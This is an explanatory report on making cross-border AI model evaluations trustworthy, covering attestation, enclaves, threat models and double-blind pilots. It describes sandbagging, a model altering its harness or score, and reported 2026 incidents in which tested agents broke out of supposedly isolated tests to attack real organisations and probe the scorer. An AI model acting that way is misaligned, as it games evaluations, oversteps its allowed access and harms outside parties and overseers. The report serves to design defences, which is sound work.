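# Whether international AI model evaluations can be trusted against nation-state adversaries

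## What an international model evaluation is and what it must guarantee

An international model evaluation is a test that one country, or a body acting for it, runs on an artificial intelligence (AI) model built in another. The tester gives the model tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software or answering graduate-level science questions, and scores the results. Governments already run these tests to learn how advanced foreign developers are. It is harder to use them to check whether another government is keeping a promise, and that use is so far hypothetical.

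Suppose state A has agreed not to deploy any model that can break into a corporate computer network without human help. A company in A has finished a new frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time), and state B wants to test it. Here A and the company together are the developer state, and B is the evaluator state. A could send B the model's test scores, but B would have no reason to believe them. A could send the model itself, but B would then have a copy of the most valuable software A has. B could instead send A its test, a simulated network for the model to attack, but A's engineers could then train the model to fail it.

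Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set three conditions for a test of this kind:

1. The evaluator has good grounds to believe that the model under test is the right one, for instance the same model that the developer has deployed.
2. Neither side's secrets leak. For the developer these are chiefly the model's weights, for the evaluator the test questions.
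3. The test measures the property that the agreement is about.

Any one of these guarantees is easy to provide if the parties give up another. If A gives B the weights, B knows which model it is testing and can test it for as long as it likes, but A has revealed its secret. If B instead sends its questions to a service that A runs, the weights stay safe, but A can read every question and B cannot tell which model is answering.

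Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds tests with the US government, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models learn widely distributed tests and "overfit" to them, so a trustworthy test needs questions that no model has seen. A worse risk between rival states is that a developer who knows the questions can train a model to do badly on only those questions, leaving its other abilities intact.

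Scher and Thiergart regard secure and authentic testing as a set of narrow technical problems, and good measurement as a long-term scientific one. Testers may lack the time, access or technique for elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. The developer, or the model itself, may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The test may also miss whole categories of risk. Better hardware can make a score authentic without solving these measurement problems. Scher and Thiergart conclude that even in a perfectly secure setting, evaluations may be unable to assess the risks of advanced systems.

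### How a chip can vouch for a model

A trained model consists of its weights, a very large file of learned numbers, and a much shorter program that runs them. Theft means copying the weights, which lets the thief run the model, and substitution means replacing them with another model's weights. B therefore needs some way to recognise the weights file without seeing it.

A hash does this. It is a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common formula, always yields 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing even one weight among a trillion produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same fingerprint. B also cannot work back from the fingerprint to the weights, so A can share it freely.

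But a fingerprint that A reads out does not prove what A's computer is running. The machine itself has to report it, in a way that its owner cannot fake. Some processors offer confidential computing, hardware features that hide data and code from the machine's operator while they are in use. The protected area inside such a processor is called an enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE). When software loads into it, the hardware can issue an attestation, a signed statement of which software it loaded and on which hardware. The signing key is held in the chip.

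Suppose A and B have registered the deployed model. Its weights *W* and code *C* give the hash *h*₀ = *H*(*W*, *C*), which begins with 7c1e. On the day of the test the check runs like this:

1. B picks a random number *n* that it has never used before and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip loads the weights and the code, computes their hash *h*, and signs the pair (*h*, *n*) with its private key.
3. B verifies the signature with the matching public key, then checks that *n* is its own number and that *h* equals *h*₀.

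If A has loaded a weaker model, the chip's hash begins with, say, e402, and B sees the mismatch. If A enters 7c1e by hand, A has no valid signature for it. A statement from an earlier, honest test also fails, because it contains the wrong *n*.

B still has to trust that the private key exists only inside the chip, and that the public key belongs to a real chip rather than a program imitating one. To confirm the second point, the chip's maker signs a certificate with a key that the maker also vouches for. The keys and certificates at the end of this chain are the root of trust. Anyone who extracts a chip's private key, or persuades the maker to certify a fake chip, can make every step of the check pass.

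An enclave can also protect both sides' secrets. A puts in encrypted weights, B puts in encrypted questions, both approve the code beforehand, and only the agreed result comes out. Small pilots have already tried such double-blind evaluations, in which the evaluator never sees the weights and the developer never sees the questions. Scher and Thiergart point out that trusted testing would then require A's participation but not necessarily its honesty. They considered hash matching solved in principle and one to four years from practical use. They were unsure whether existing AI chips could withstand a state's intelligence services, and if the chips had unfixable flaws, they expected a solution to take several years. The check also covers only models that A has declared.

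### Open weights, the easy case

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Testing these open-weight models needs no treaty, and the US government does it regularly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

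In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It ran the weights on cloud machines with Nvidia H200 and B200 chips, using DeepSeek's recommended settings. To rule out a mistake in its own setup, it first reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions. CAISI needed nothing from DeepSeek beyond the published weights. There was little doubt about which model it was testing, since anyone can download the same file and compare hashes. The questions were less well protected, since CAISI described only two of its nine benchmarks as held out and DeepSeek had already run others, including GPQA-Diamond, for its own report.

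The results show why a tester wants its own questions. On GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% and Opus 4.6, a model from the US company Anthropic, scored 91%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and has not published, they scored 44% and 60%. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 matched American models that were about two months old, while on CAISI's it was close to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it did not pick them to suit the result. But the eight-month figure still depends on one government's choice of tests for a rival's product.

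Such tests can also be quick. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested the earlier DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. The Commerce Department then held the results for months because its leadership could not decide what to do with them.

Open weights let testers know which published model they have and remove most of the secrecy problem, but the whole measurement problem remains. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found, among other things, that the behaviour and security properties of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. The finding is part of an argument for American alternatives to those models, but independent evidence supports it. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it found the model highly censored in Chinese and relatively uncensored in English,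 Spanish and Arabic. A test in English alone would therefore have understated the censorship. The security firm Irregular, whose work The Straits Times covered in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, found that another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, repeatedly reproduced computer code from memory after being explicitly told not to. Its answers were correct, so a test that scored only correctness would have counted them as successes.

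### Closed weights, and how much rests on goodwill

A closed model stays on its developer's machines, and outsiders reach it through a service that the developer controls. A test of Kimi K3, a large model from Moonshot AI, shows on a small scale how this can limit evaluators. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, and CAISI could run only a selection of their cyber tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. They estimated its overall cyber capability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, with a wider margin of error than for the other models.

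One of the other exercises, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, comes close to testing the promise in the case of A and B. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, on a network with no active defenders. A and B would have to decide before any test whether a result like this means that a model "can" break into a network.

For comparison, the institutes used closed American models with the public versions' safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. Testers have to rely on the developer to supply the correct model without safeguards. A hostile developer could connect the tester's account to a weaker model, or record the questions and train on them before the next round.

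Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that external evaluations rest almost entirely on trust that developers are not acting as adversaries. They also noted that developers often modify a model between the outside test and the public release, so the right-model condition can fail even if no one cheats. An institute testing a company in its own or a friendly country can accept these weaknesses because the company has a reputation and a relationship to lose. B has much less reason to trust a company backed by A's government.

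Cooperation among governments has so far improved the quality of tests more than their security. According to Just Security, the United States and nine other governments, including the United Kingdom, share evaluation methods through an international network. China is not a member. Two members tested Kimi K3 together and published their assessment within days, which is useful practice. But sharing methods does not enable testers to verify which model is answering, and it does not protect model weights.

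The European Union relies on legal compulsion. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts, when the provider's documents are not enough to establish whether the model complies, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can demand access through the developer's interface or by further technical means, including source code. If a provider refuses, Article 101 lets the Commission fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover American and Chinese companies that place a model on the EU market. The Act does not apply to AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, which are the systems a rival state would most want to examine. The threat of a fine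 can make a company open an interface, but the Commission would still need to confirm that the model behind it is the one the public uses.

The burden falls unevenly on the United States and China. The Straits Times noted that leading American companies have largely kept their most powerful models behind their own services, while Chinese developers have embraced open weights. Washington can therefore test the best published Chinese models without permission, but Beijing cannot do the same with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If the two countries agreed to test each other's models, the hard case of testing a model with unpublished weights would at first arise mostly for American models. That would change as soon as a leading Chinese developer stopped publishing its weights or withheld a better model.

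No such agreement is in sight. In September 2026, the US and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on AI, which Washington calls "super intelligence", and a channel for reporting incidents. Both official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026), describe the dialogue's purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Comparing methods would not give either side access to the other's models.

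Bessent afterwards announced a different result, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included that understanding. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, had thought even the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that the relationship would allow.

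## Listing what must be protected and from whom

If A and B ever agreed to a test, their engineers would first need a threat model, which lists what each side must protect, who might attack it, and how capable those attackers are. Without one, nobody can judge whether a safeguard is good enough. A locked server room stops a burglar, but not the government that employs the guards. Companies usually write these lists with outsiders in mind, but A and B would each have to list the other as a possible attacker.

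### What each side could lose

A's most valuable asset is the weights. The US research organisation RAND (2024) studied how to protect weights from theft and cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that cost. To run the model, he needs only enough computing power and the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which he may be able to work out from the weights.

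The size of the file helps A. Frontier models take up terabytes, and if the only cable out of the test room carries one megabit per second, copying a single terabyte through it takes about three months. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to normal service. The limits are easier to impose on a test than on a public service, because very little besides the result needs to leave the room.

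A slow cable does not protect the architecture or the inference code, the program that runs the model, because both are small. They can reveal methods that took A years to develop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work from weights to this kind of know-how. It reports that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. It also lists 44 ways to obtain such knowledge, some of which require only a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A visiting team of evaluators is therefore a risk to A even if it never has access to the weights.

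B's questions are small too, so A could copy them without B noticing and train on them before the next test. B also needs to protect its methods, such as how it prompts the model, which tools it provides and how it marks the answers.

Some of B's tests contain dangerous knowledge. To find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, B has to write down which steps it considers difficult and what a correct answer looks like. A simulated computer network may reveal which weaknesses B's intelligence services know about. B may worry more about losing this knowledge than about losing the test questions.

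Both sides need an accurate result. B worries that a dangerous model will get a false clean score. A worries that B will announce a violation that never happened, and that A will be unable to disprove it without revealing its secrets. The test also has to be completed, and whoever runs the building can cut the power halfway through.

### Who could attack, and from what position

The developer state, A, already has the model's weights, so it would try to steal the secret test questions of the evaluator state, B, and manipulate the result to get a good score. B wants the weights and A's methods, and it may want the model to score badly. B's test software runs next to A's weights, which gives B access that attackers normally have to break in to get. A few lines in that software that smuggle data out could look like ordinary scoring code.

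The cloud operator and the chip maker also hold powerful positions. The cloud operator owns the machines, and its staff can reach the hardware, the network and the logs. The chip maker controls the root of trust and could certify a fake chip, by choice or under a legal order.

A third state, C, may want the weights as much as B does. If A's own data centres are hard to enter, C will look for an easier way in, and the test site may offer one. C might also gain from a false result that wrecked the agreement. A and B both want to keep C out, so they can plan that part of the defence openly.

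The list of threats should also include the model being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

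METR thought the OpenAI agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. This is a problem for both A and B, because a model that targets the scorer endangers B's questions and the integrity of the score, even if no government told it to. There is also a diplomatic risk if a model escapes from a test in A and reaches a computer in B, because B might be unable to tell whether it was an accident or an attack.

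There is little published guidance on the threat from a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) treat such a model as a form of insider threat. They argue that defences against states already cover much of the problem, but their first draft has no measures designed specifically for misaligned models. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts to rank areas of work. Studying how AI systems might attack the infrastructure that hosts them came fifth for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations.

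### How capable an attacker to plan for

RAND sorts attackers into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines a matching security level for each, SL1 to SL5. Each security level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Attacker level | Whose operations | Examples of what the matching security level adds |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | SL1: access controls, multi-factor login |
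| OC2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | SL2: weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: software interfaces that make weights hard to copy, two independent layers of defence |
| OC4 | Standard operations of leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | SL4: confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
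| OC5 | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5: weight storage on a fully isolated network, eight independent layers |

The levels describe operations rather than countries. According to RAND, the top cyber powers can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but even they rarely run one at OC5. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from password cracking to bribery and military takeover. It judged eight probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against them.

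For OC5, Thiergart and colleagues assume an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. These people have expertise years ahead of anything public and can use infrastructure and access their state has built up over decades. RAND adds that defenders should expect capable attackers to use unpublished methods. The usual estimates of what an attack costs are also misleading at this level, because a state that has already developed a tool can reuse it for little extra money.

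RAND's experts largely agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed sharply about the highest. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND's definitions reflect this doubt. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart the matching attackers, but SL5 requires only a plausible claim that it can. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable.

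A and B should still plan for OC5. A state would use one of its rare top-priority operations to get the weights of a rival's best model, or proof that the rival is breaking an agreement. Planning for less would require some reason to think the other side did not much care about getting them.

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is the newest attempt at a standard for SL5, the top level. They published version 0.1 in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose contributors include security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft puts development work on a network with no outside connection and keeps the machines that handle the weights in a separate zone inside a single building. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to stop the weights from leaving even if every other defence fails. This zone,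 called the "Weight Enclave", is a set of machines and is much larger than the enclave inside a chip.

RAND's 2024 report dealt only with stolen weights. The draft also covers research, the data that goes into a model and the outputs that come out. But it has only one defender, the AI company, which is a problem in a test between rivals. Under the draft, all data from outside must be held in isolation until it has passed automated screening and human review, and all code must pass testing before it can run near the weights. B's questions are outside data, so if A followed the draft, A's staff would read them before the model did. A site could therefore meet SL5 in full and protect A's weights well while exposing B's test to A.

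### What existing frameworks say about outside testers

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) applies RAND's levels to remote tests of general-purpose AI (GPAI). In a black-box test, the evaluator sees only the model's answers. Deeper tests also give access to some of the model's internal workings, which can reveal more about the model and expose more of A's secrets.

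The paper adds a second scale to RAND's, from I1 to I5, which rates how much a threat depends on someone intending harm. An access key that someone posts online by mistake is OC1 and I1. An evaluator who stores login details carelessly is OC3 and I2. State espionage is OC5 and I5, and so are side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as a machine's power consumption or timing. These placements are the paper's own illustrations and are not based on measurements. The intent scale is still useful to A and B because a hostile state will exploit a leaked key, and a threat model that lists only deliberate attacks will omit the mistake that exposed it.

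In Tlaie and Farrell's espionage example, the attacker may steal the weights or manipulate the evaluation itself. RAND's weight-theft framework leaves out the second threat. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer on-site tests, which they say allow full control over access to the model, but they considered these unfeasible for now because no international body oversees AI as the International Atomic Energy Agency oversees nuclear energy, and states would fear that inspectors were spies. On-site testing also favours the host, which would have full control over access to any questions the visiting team brings into its data centre.

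The most detailed list of risks comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, sort the dangers of letting outsiders test a closed model into seven categories:

- model theft: copying the weights, or training an imitation on the model's answers
- capability reconstruction: learning enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one
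- model manipulation: changing the model itself, for instance by planting a hidden trigger
- jailbreak or safety bypass: getting the model to ignore its safeguards
- accidental exposure: leaking sensitive information through error or poor protection
- credential compromise: stealing an evaluator's login
- access persistence: using access that stays open after the test has ended

Any of these may lead to weaponisation, the use of the model to do real harm, which the authors treat as an outcome.

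The paper's access-risk matrix then rates each kind of access an evaluator might have as low, medium or high for each of these risks. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that access. Asking the model questions rates high for jailbreaks and medium for theft. Reading the model's internals raises the theft rating to high. Permission to change the internals is the most dangerous kind of access overall. Access to the computing infrastructure rates high for stolen credentials and for lingering access, which, according to the paper, is hardest to detect and revoke there. A could use the matrix to decide which access to refuse. B may not need to change the weights, for example, to test whether a model can break into a network.

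The ratings are based on academic research, reported incidents and expert judgement. Hurel and colleagues held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts in all, including people from frontier AI companies. They call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Google, whose models outsiders test, supported the project, but the paper does not necessarily represent its views.

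The framework also leaves out tests by governments, which are the only kind that matters to A and B. It concentrates on human attackers, so a model that breaks out by itself falls outside its main focus. It mostly covers what an evaluator's access could do to a developer. The matrix includes the evaluator's methods, but as something that might leak by accident. None of the seven categories covers a developer who reads the questions on purpose or connects the tester to a weaker model.

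Some of the advice still applies. B's logins can expire automatically, both sides can log every session, and neither should get more access than the task requires. The contractual measures are less useful. Hurel and colleagues suggest clauses on intellectual property, data destruction and breach reporting, but these depend on enforcement, and B is unlikely to win a case against A's intelligence service in A's courts.

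### When the attacker owns the building

Most security advice assumes that a company is defending its own premises with the support of the police and the courts. RAND mainly considered a foreign state trying to steal weights in secret. It warned that companies will find protection significantly harder in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power at home. A test between rival states would normally face this problem, since a site in either country is on one side's home soil.

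Suppose the test takes place in A's data centre. A controls the guards, cameras and visitor log that an outside attacker would have to get past, and the agencies that run background checks on the staff also work for A. A can prepare the machines before B's team arrives, and it keeps them afterwards, with unlimited time to take them apart. A therefore also holds any evidence of tampering that B might look for. B cannot rely on any safeguard that A's people operate. Moving the test to B reverses the problem and puts A's weights at risk.

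The power to compel companies also shortens the list of attackers, but it makes defence harder. If A can order a cloud operator to cooperate and keep quiet, B should treat the operator and A's intelligence service as one attacker, along with any chip maker under A's law. RAND's SL5 calls for eight independent layers of defence, but layers run by eight companies are not independent if one government can give orders to all of them.

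The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted seem to have accepted that technology alone will not keep states out. They ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first. Deterrence would help A and B only if cheating had a good chance of being detected, so the two would need safeguards that each can check without trusting the machine's owner.

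The requirements below follow from these assets and attackers, and some of them conflict. A will want to inspect everything that goes near its weights, including B's questions, which B will want nobody to see. The two sides have to settle this before they choose any hardware.

| Asset | Attacker | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Evaluator state | B's test code has no way to send the weights out, and only the agreed result leaves the room |
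| Weights | Cloud operator, third state | Nobody with physical access to the machine can read the weights, even while the model is running |
| Architecture and inference code | Evaluator state | B's staff see no source code, and A limits what they can learn from screens and conversations |
| Test questions | Developer state, cloud operator | Nobody on A's side can read the questions or the model's answers, during the test or later from logs |
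| Test methods and knowledge of hazards | Developer state, third state | The released result reveals no more about the test than B has agreed to |
| Honest result | Developer state | B can confirm that it tested the right model, and it looks for deliberate underperformance |
| Honest result | Evaluator state | B fixes the scoring rules in advance, and A can confirm that B followed them |
| Honest result and both sides' secrets | Chip maker | No single company or government can forge the proof of what ran on the machine |
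| Test questions and honest result | The tested model | The model cannot reach the scorer or the answer key |
| Outside computer systems | The tested model | The test machines have no route to any outside network, and either side can stop the test |
| Completion of the test | Whoever owns the building | The agreement says in advance what follows if the owner delays or interrupts the test |

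## Running an evaluation inside a confidential-computing chip

Confidential computing offers a way to avoid the conflict over B's questions, which A wants to inspect and B wants to hide. A and B first agree on what a machine will do with their secrets. They send the secrets in only after each has checked that the machine is running exactly the agreed software.

In principle, homomorphic encryption could do this on any computer, without relying on trusted hardware, because the data stays encrypted while it is processed. But *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik et al., 2025) puts the computing overhead at up to 10,000 times, which rules it out for large language models. An enclave works at close to normal speed, but it decrypts the data inside the hardware, so A and B have to trust that hardware.

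AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), with an ordinary processor (CPU) feeding them work, and the protection has to cover both. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design in which the CPU decrypts the data inside a protected area, then encrypts it again and sends it to the GPU. This protected area is often a confidential virtual machine, a complete operating system running in memory that the CPU encrypts. The owner of the physical machine can start and stop the virtual machine but cannot read its contents.

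### The procedure, step by step

Suppose A and B rent a machine in a commercial cloud. The steps below follow *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), except that both sides approve the code before they send in any secrets, as in an earlier pilot.

1. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. It can switch the enclave off at any time but has no other special power over it.
2. As the machine starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it, from the firmware up to the program that will manage the test.
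3. A and B each send the enclave a new random number. The enclave answers with an attestation that contains the hashes, the random number and a public key it has just created. Each side checks the signature, the number and the hashes for itself.
4. A submits the code that runs the model, and B submits the code that asks the questions and marks the answers. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it.
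5. A sends in the weights and B sends in the questions, over encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
6. The enclave runs the approved code.
7. It releases the agreed result to one side or both.
8. It shuts down and destroys the key that encrypted its memory, so nobody can read what is left there.

The public key in step 3 prevents A from showing B a genuine attestation from one machine while routing B's questions to another. Because the key is part of the signed attestation, B knows that its connection ends in the machine it has just checked.

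B also has to write test code for a model it has never seen. A can supply a mock, a fake model that accepts the same inputs and returns the same kind of output as the real one. B can likewise supply fake questions.

### Knowing what the hashes stand for

The hashes in step 2 form a chain. A common method keeps a running value *r* and updates it for every layer *L* of software:

*r*ₙ = *H*(*r*ₙ₋₁, *H*(*L*ₙ))

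The final value changes if anyone alters a layer or loads the layers in a different order. Each layer measures the next one and records the result before handing over control, so code in a tampered layer runs too late to conceal the change. The GPU goes through its own measured start and produces its own signed report.

B still cannot tell from a hash what the software does. It needs the source code and a way to confirm that this code produced the software on the machine. This is normally hard because two people who build a program from the same source often get slightly different files, for instance when the build tools insert the date, and the hashes then differ completely. A reproducible build removes these differences, so the same source always produces an identical file. B can then read the source, build the program on its own computers and compare the hash with the one in the attestation.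 It could also leave the rebuilding to someone it trusts. If the program was swapped, one honest rebuilder can expose this by publishing the mismatch.

Only the chip maker can rebuild the CPU's microcode and security firmware, the lowest layers, because their source is secret. Trask and colleagues consider this acceptable because users already depend on the maker to sign the attestation. They add that every customer gets the same firmware, so a cloud operator cannot give one victim a special version. That argument assumes the maker and the operator do not collude, which A and B may not be able to take for granted.

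The software itself must also be secure. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that still allows remote logins. An administrator could wait until B has checked the attestation, then log in and change the code. An enclave for a double-blind test therefore runs an operating system that supports no keyboard, screen or remote login, and its programs can send out only what the agreement allows.

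### Approving code that stays partly hidden

Step 4 is easy if both sides will show all their code, but A's code can reveal how it builds its models, and B's can reveal how it tests them. Trask and colleagues' solution relies on the fact that even secret code is made up of ordinary small operations. A model's inference code mostly multiplies and adds large tables of numbers using public libraries such as PyTorch, and the secret is how A combines these operations.

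A can therefore black out the sensitive parts of its code, and the enclave checks that the hidden lines call only operations from an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers. The list excludes opening a network connection, so B knows that the hidden lines cannot send its questions anywhere, even though it never learns what they compute. B can hide parts of its marking code from A in the same way.

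This protects secrets but does not prevent cheating. A's hidden code could lower the score by adding random noise to the model's calculations, using only approved additions. B would have to detect that by other means, such as checking that A's deployed model runs the same code. B's hidden code writes the result, so it could hide small pieces of the weights in the last digits of a score. A can limit this by agreeing with B on the score's format. A score in whole per cent has only 101 possible values, so it can carry less than seven bits.

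### The 2024 trial with GPT-2

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, ran the first pilot in 2024 with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe it as more a test of whether two organisations could agree on a computation than a test of the chips. The pilot used GPT-2, an old and public model, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, in place of AISI's secret questions. The enclave ran on an NVIDIA H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud, and OpenMined's program PySyft managed the approvals.

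A researcher wrote the test using mock versions of the model and the data. Both organisations then reviewed and signed all the code without seeing the other side's real assets. The pilot did not hide the model's architecture.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with all the participants on a call. Moving the assets into the enclave, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%. The participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run. Because the model and the questions were public, neither side had secrets at risk, and the pilot could show only that the steps work together.

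### The 2026 trial with Gemini

A trial with real secrets followed two years later. Google DeepMind announced it on 27 August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), which describes it as the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, "frontier class" model. Trask and colleagues give the details in their technical paper.

The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google has not published. It ran on one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory in Google's cloud, again with PySyft. Calling it "frontier class" is generous, because Flash Lite is a lightweight model from an older generation. A model that runs on one such GPU is far smaller than the terabyte-sized models that A would want to protect.

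OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that two outside groups tested it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) went first, using reserve prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used a private set of prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

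AVERI encrypted its prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its staff judge them, so the full answers left the enclave rather than only a score. Google could accept that for a model anyone can query, but A might object if its model were unreleased or had its safeguards switched off.

Trask and colleagues give no scores and do not say how many prompts the testers used, so the paper provides evidence about the procedure but little about Gemini. It does show that a company and evaluators were both willing to trust real secrets to an enclave. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 account reports any attempt to attack an enclave.

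The Gemini trial also skipped three of the checks that the procedure calls for, and the paper discloses all of them:

- **Uninspected code.** Gemini's inference software includes proprietary parts that Google could not easily replace with public libraries. The team judged the rewriting too large a job for the pilot, so some code ran without inspection and outside the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
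- **Builds that outsiders cannot reproduce.** Google publishes the source and the expected hashes of the enclave's operating system, and outsiders have validated its build process. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody without those keys can produce an identical file.
- **Google's own attestation service.** Google's services signed and verified the attestation report.

These gaps matter little between Google and a partner it invited, but they would be serious between A and B. Google owned the model, ran the cloud, supplied the operating system and vouched for the attestation. If A had all those roles, it could issue a valid-looking attestation for an enclave that copied every question, and B would have no independent way to detect the copying.

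All three gaps look fixable, and Trask and colleagues say they plan to return to them. B could verify the hardware's signature itself, and the 2024 team had already pointed out that anyone could run an attestation service. The uninspected code is the hardest problem, because A's newest methods are what it least wants to show. A partial fix would be to lock the hidden code in a compartment with no network access and let inspected software control the only way out. According to Tinfoil (2026), whose platform the audit uses, the Brussels think tank Pour Demain has designed an enclave audit with similar controls on outgoing data. The design also gives auditors limited access to the model's internals.

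### What attestation misses once the test is running

Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also make it safer to test models with advanced hacking skills. They suggest that if a model tried to change its weights, its sandbox or its harness (the program that gives it tasks and scores its work), the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. That would be valuable after the July break-in at Hugging Face.

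But the attestation in their own procedure would not do this, because the machine takes the hashes while it loads the software. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as "typically a one-time startup event". *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a similar scheme for safety benchmarks, in which the signed measurements likewise cover the firmware and the enclave image that the machine loads.

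Suppose A's model finds a bug in the harness an hour into the test and changes its own score in memory. The signed hashes still match because they describe the harness as it was an hour earlier. B could ask for a new attestation with a new random number, but would get the same hashes unless software inside the enclave had detected and recorded the change. The same paper's example of the administrator who logs in after the check illustrates the same problem.

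The start-up hashes do not cover the weights, because the weights enter the enclave after it has started. The approved code has to hash the weights as they arrive and report the value to B, and it would have to hash them again at the end to show that they had not changed.

A and B could protect the test against a tampering model using more ordinary parts. They could run the model and the scorer in separate enclaves with a narrow channel between them, make the harness files read-only, and add a monitor that stops the test if anything changes. Attestation would then prove that these safeguards were in place at the start, but not that they were free of bugs. The danger of tampering was small in the Gemini trial because the model only answered prompts. It would be greater in a test of whether a model can break into a network, because the model has to be allowed to run its own programs.

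### How much speed the protection costs

Encryption slows a model down, but estimates of how much vary widely. Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich measured the slowdown on the H100, a chip from NVIDIA's Hopper generation. Most of the other figures are for the newer Blackwell generation and come from companies with a stake in the technology. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same jobs on the same machine with protection on and off. NVIDIA, Tinfoil (2026) and Yin and Wang (2026) have also published results.

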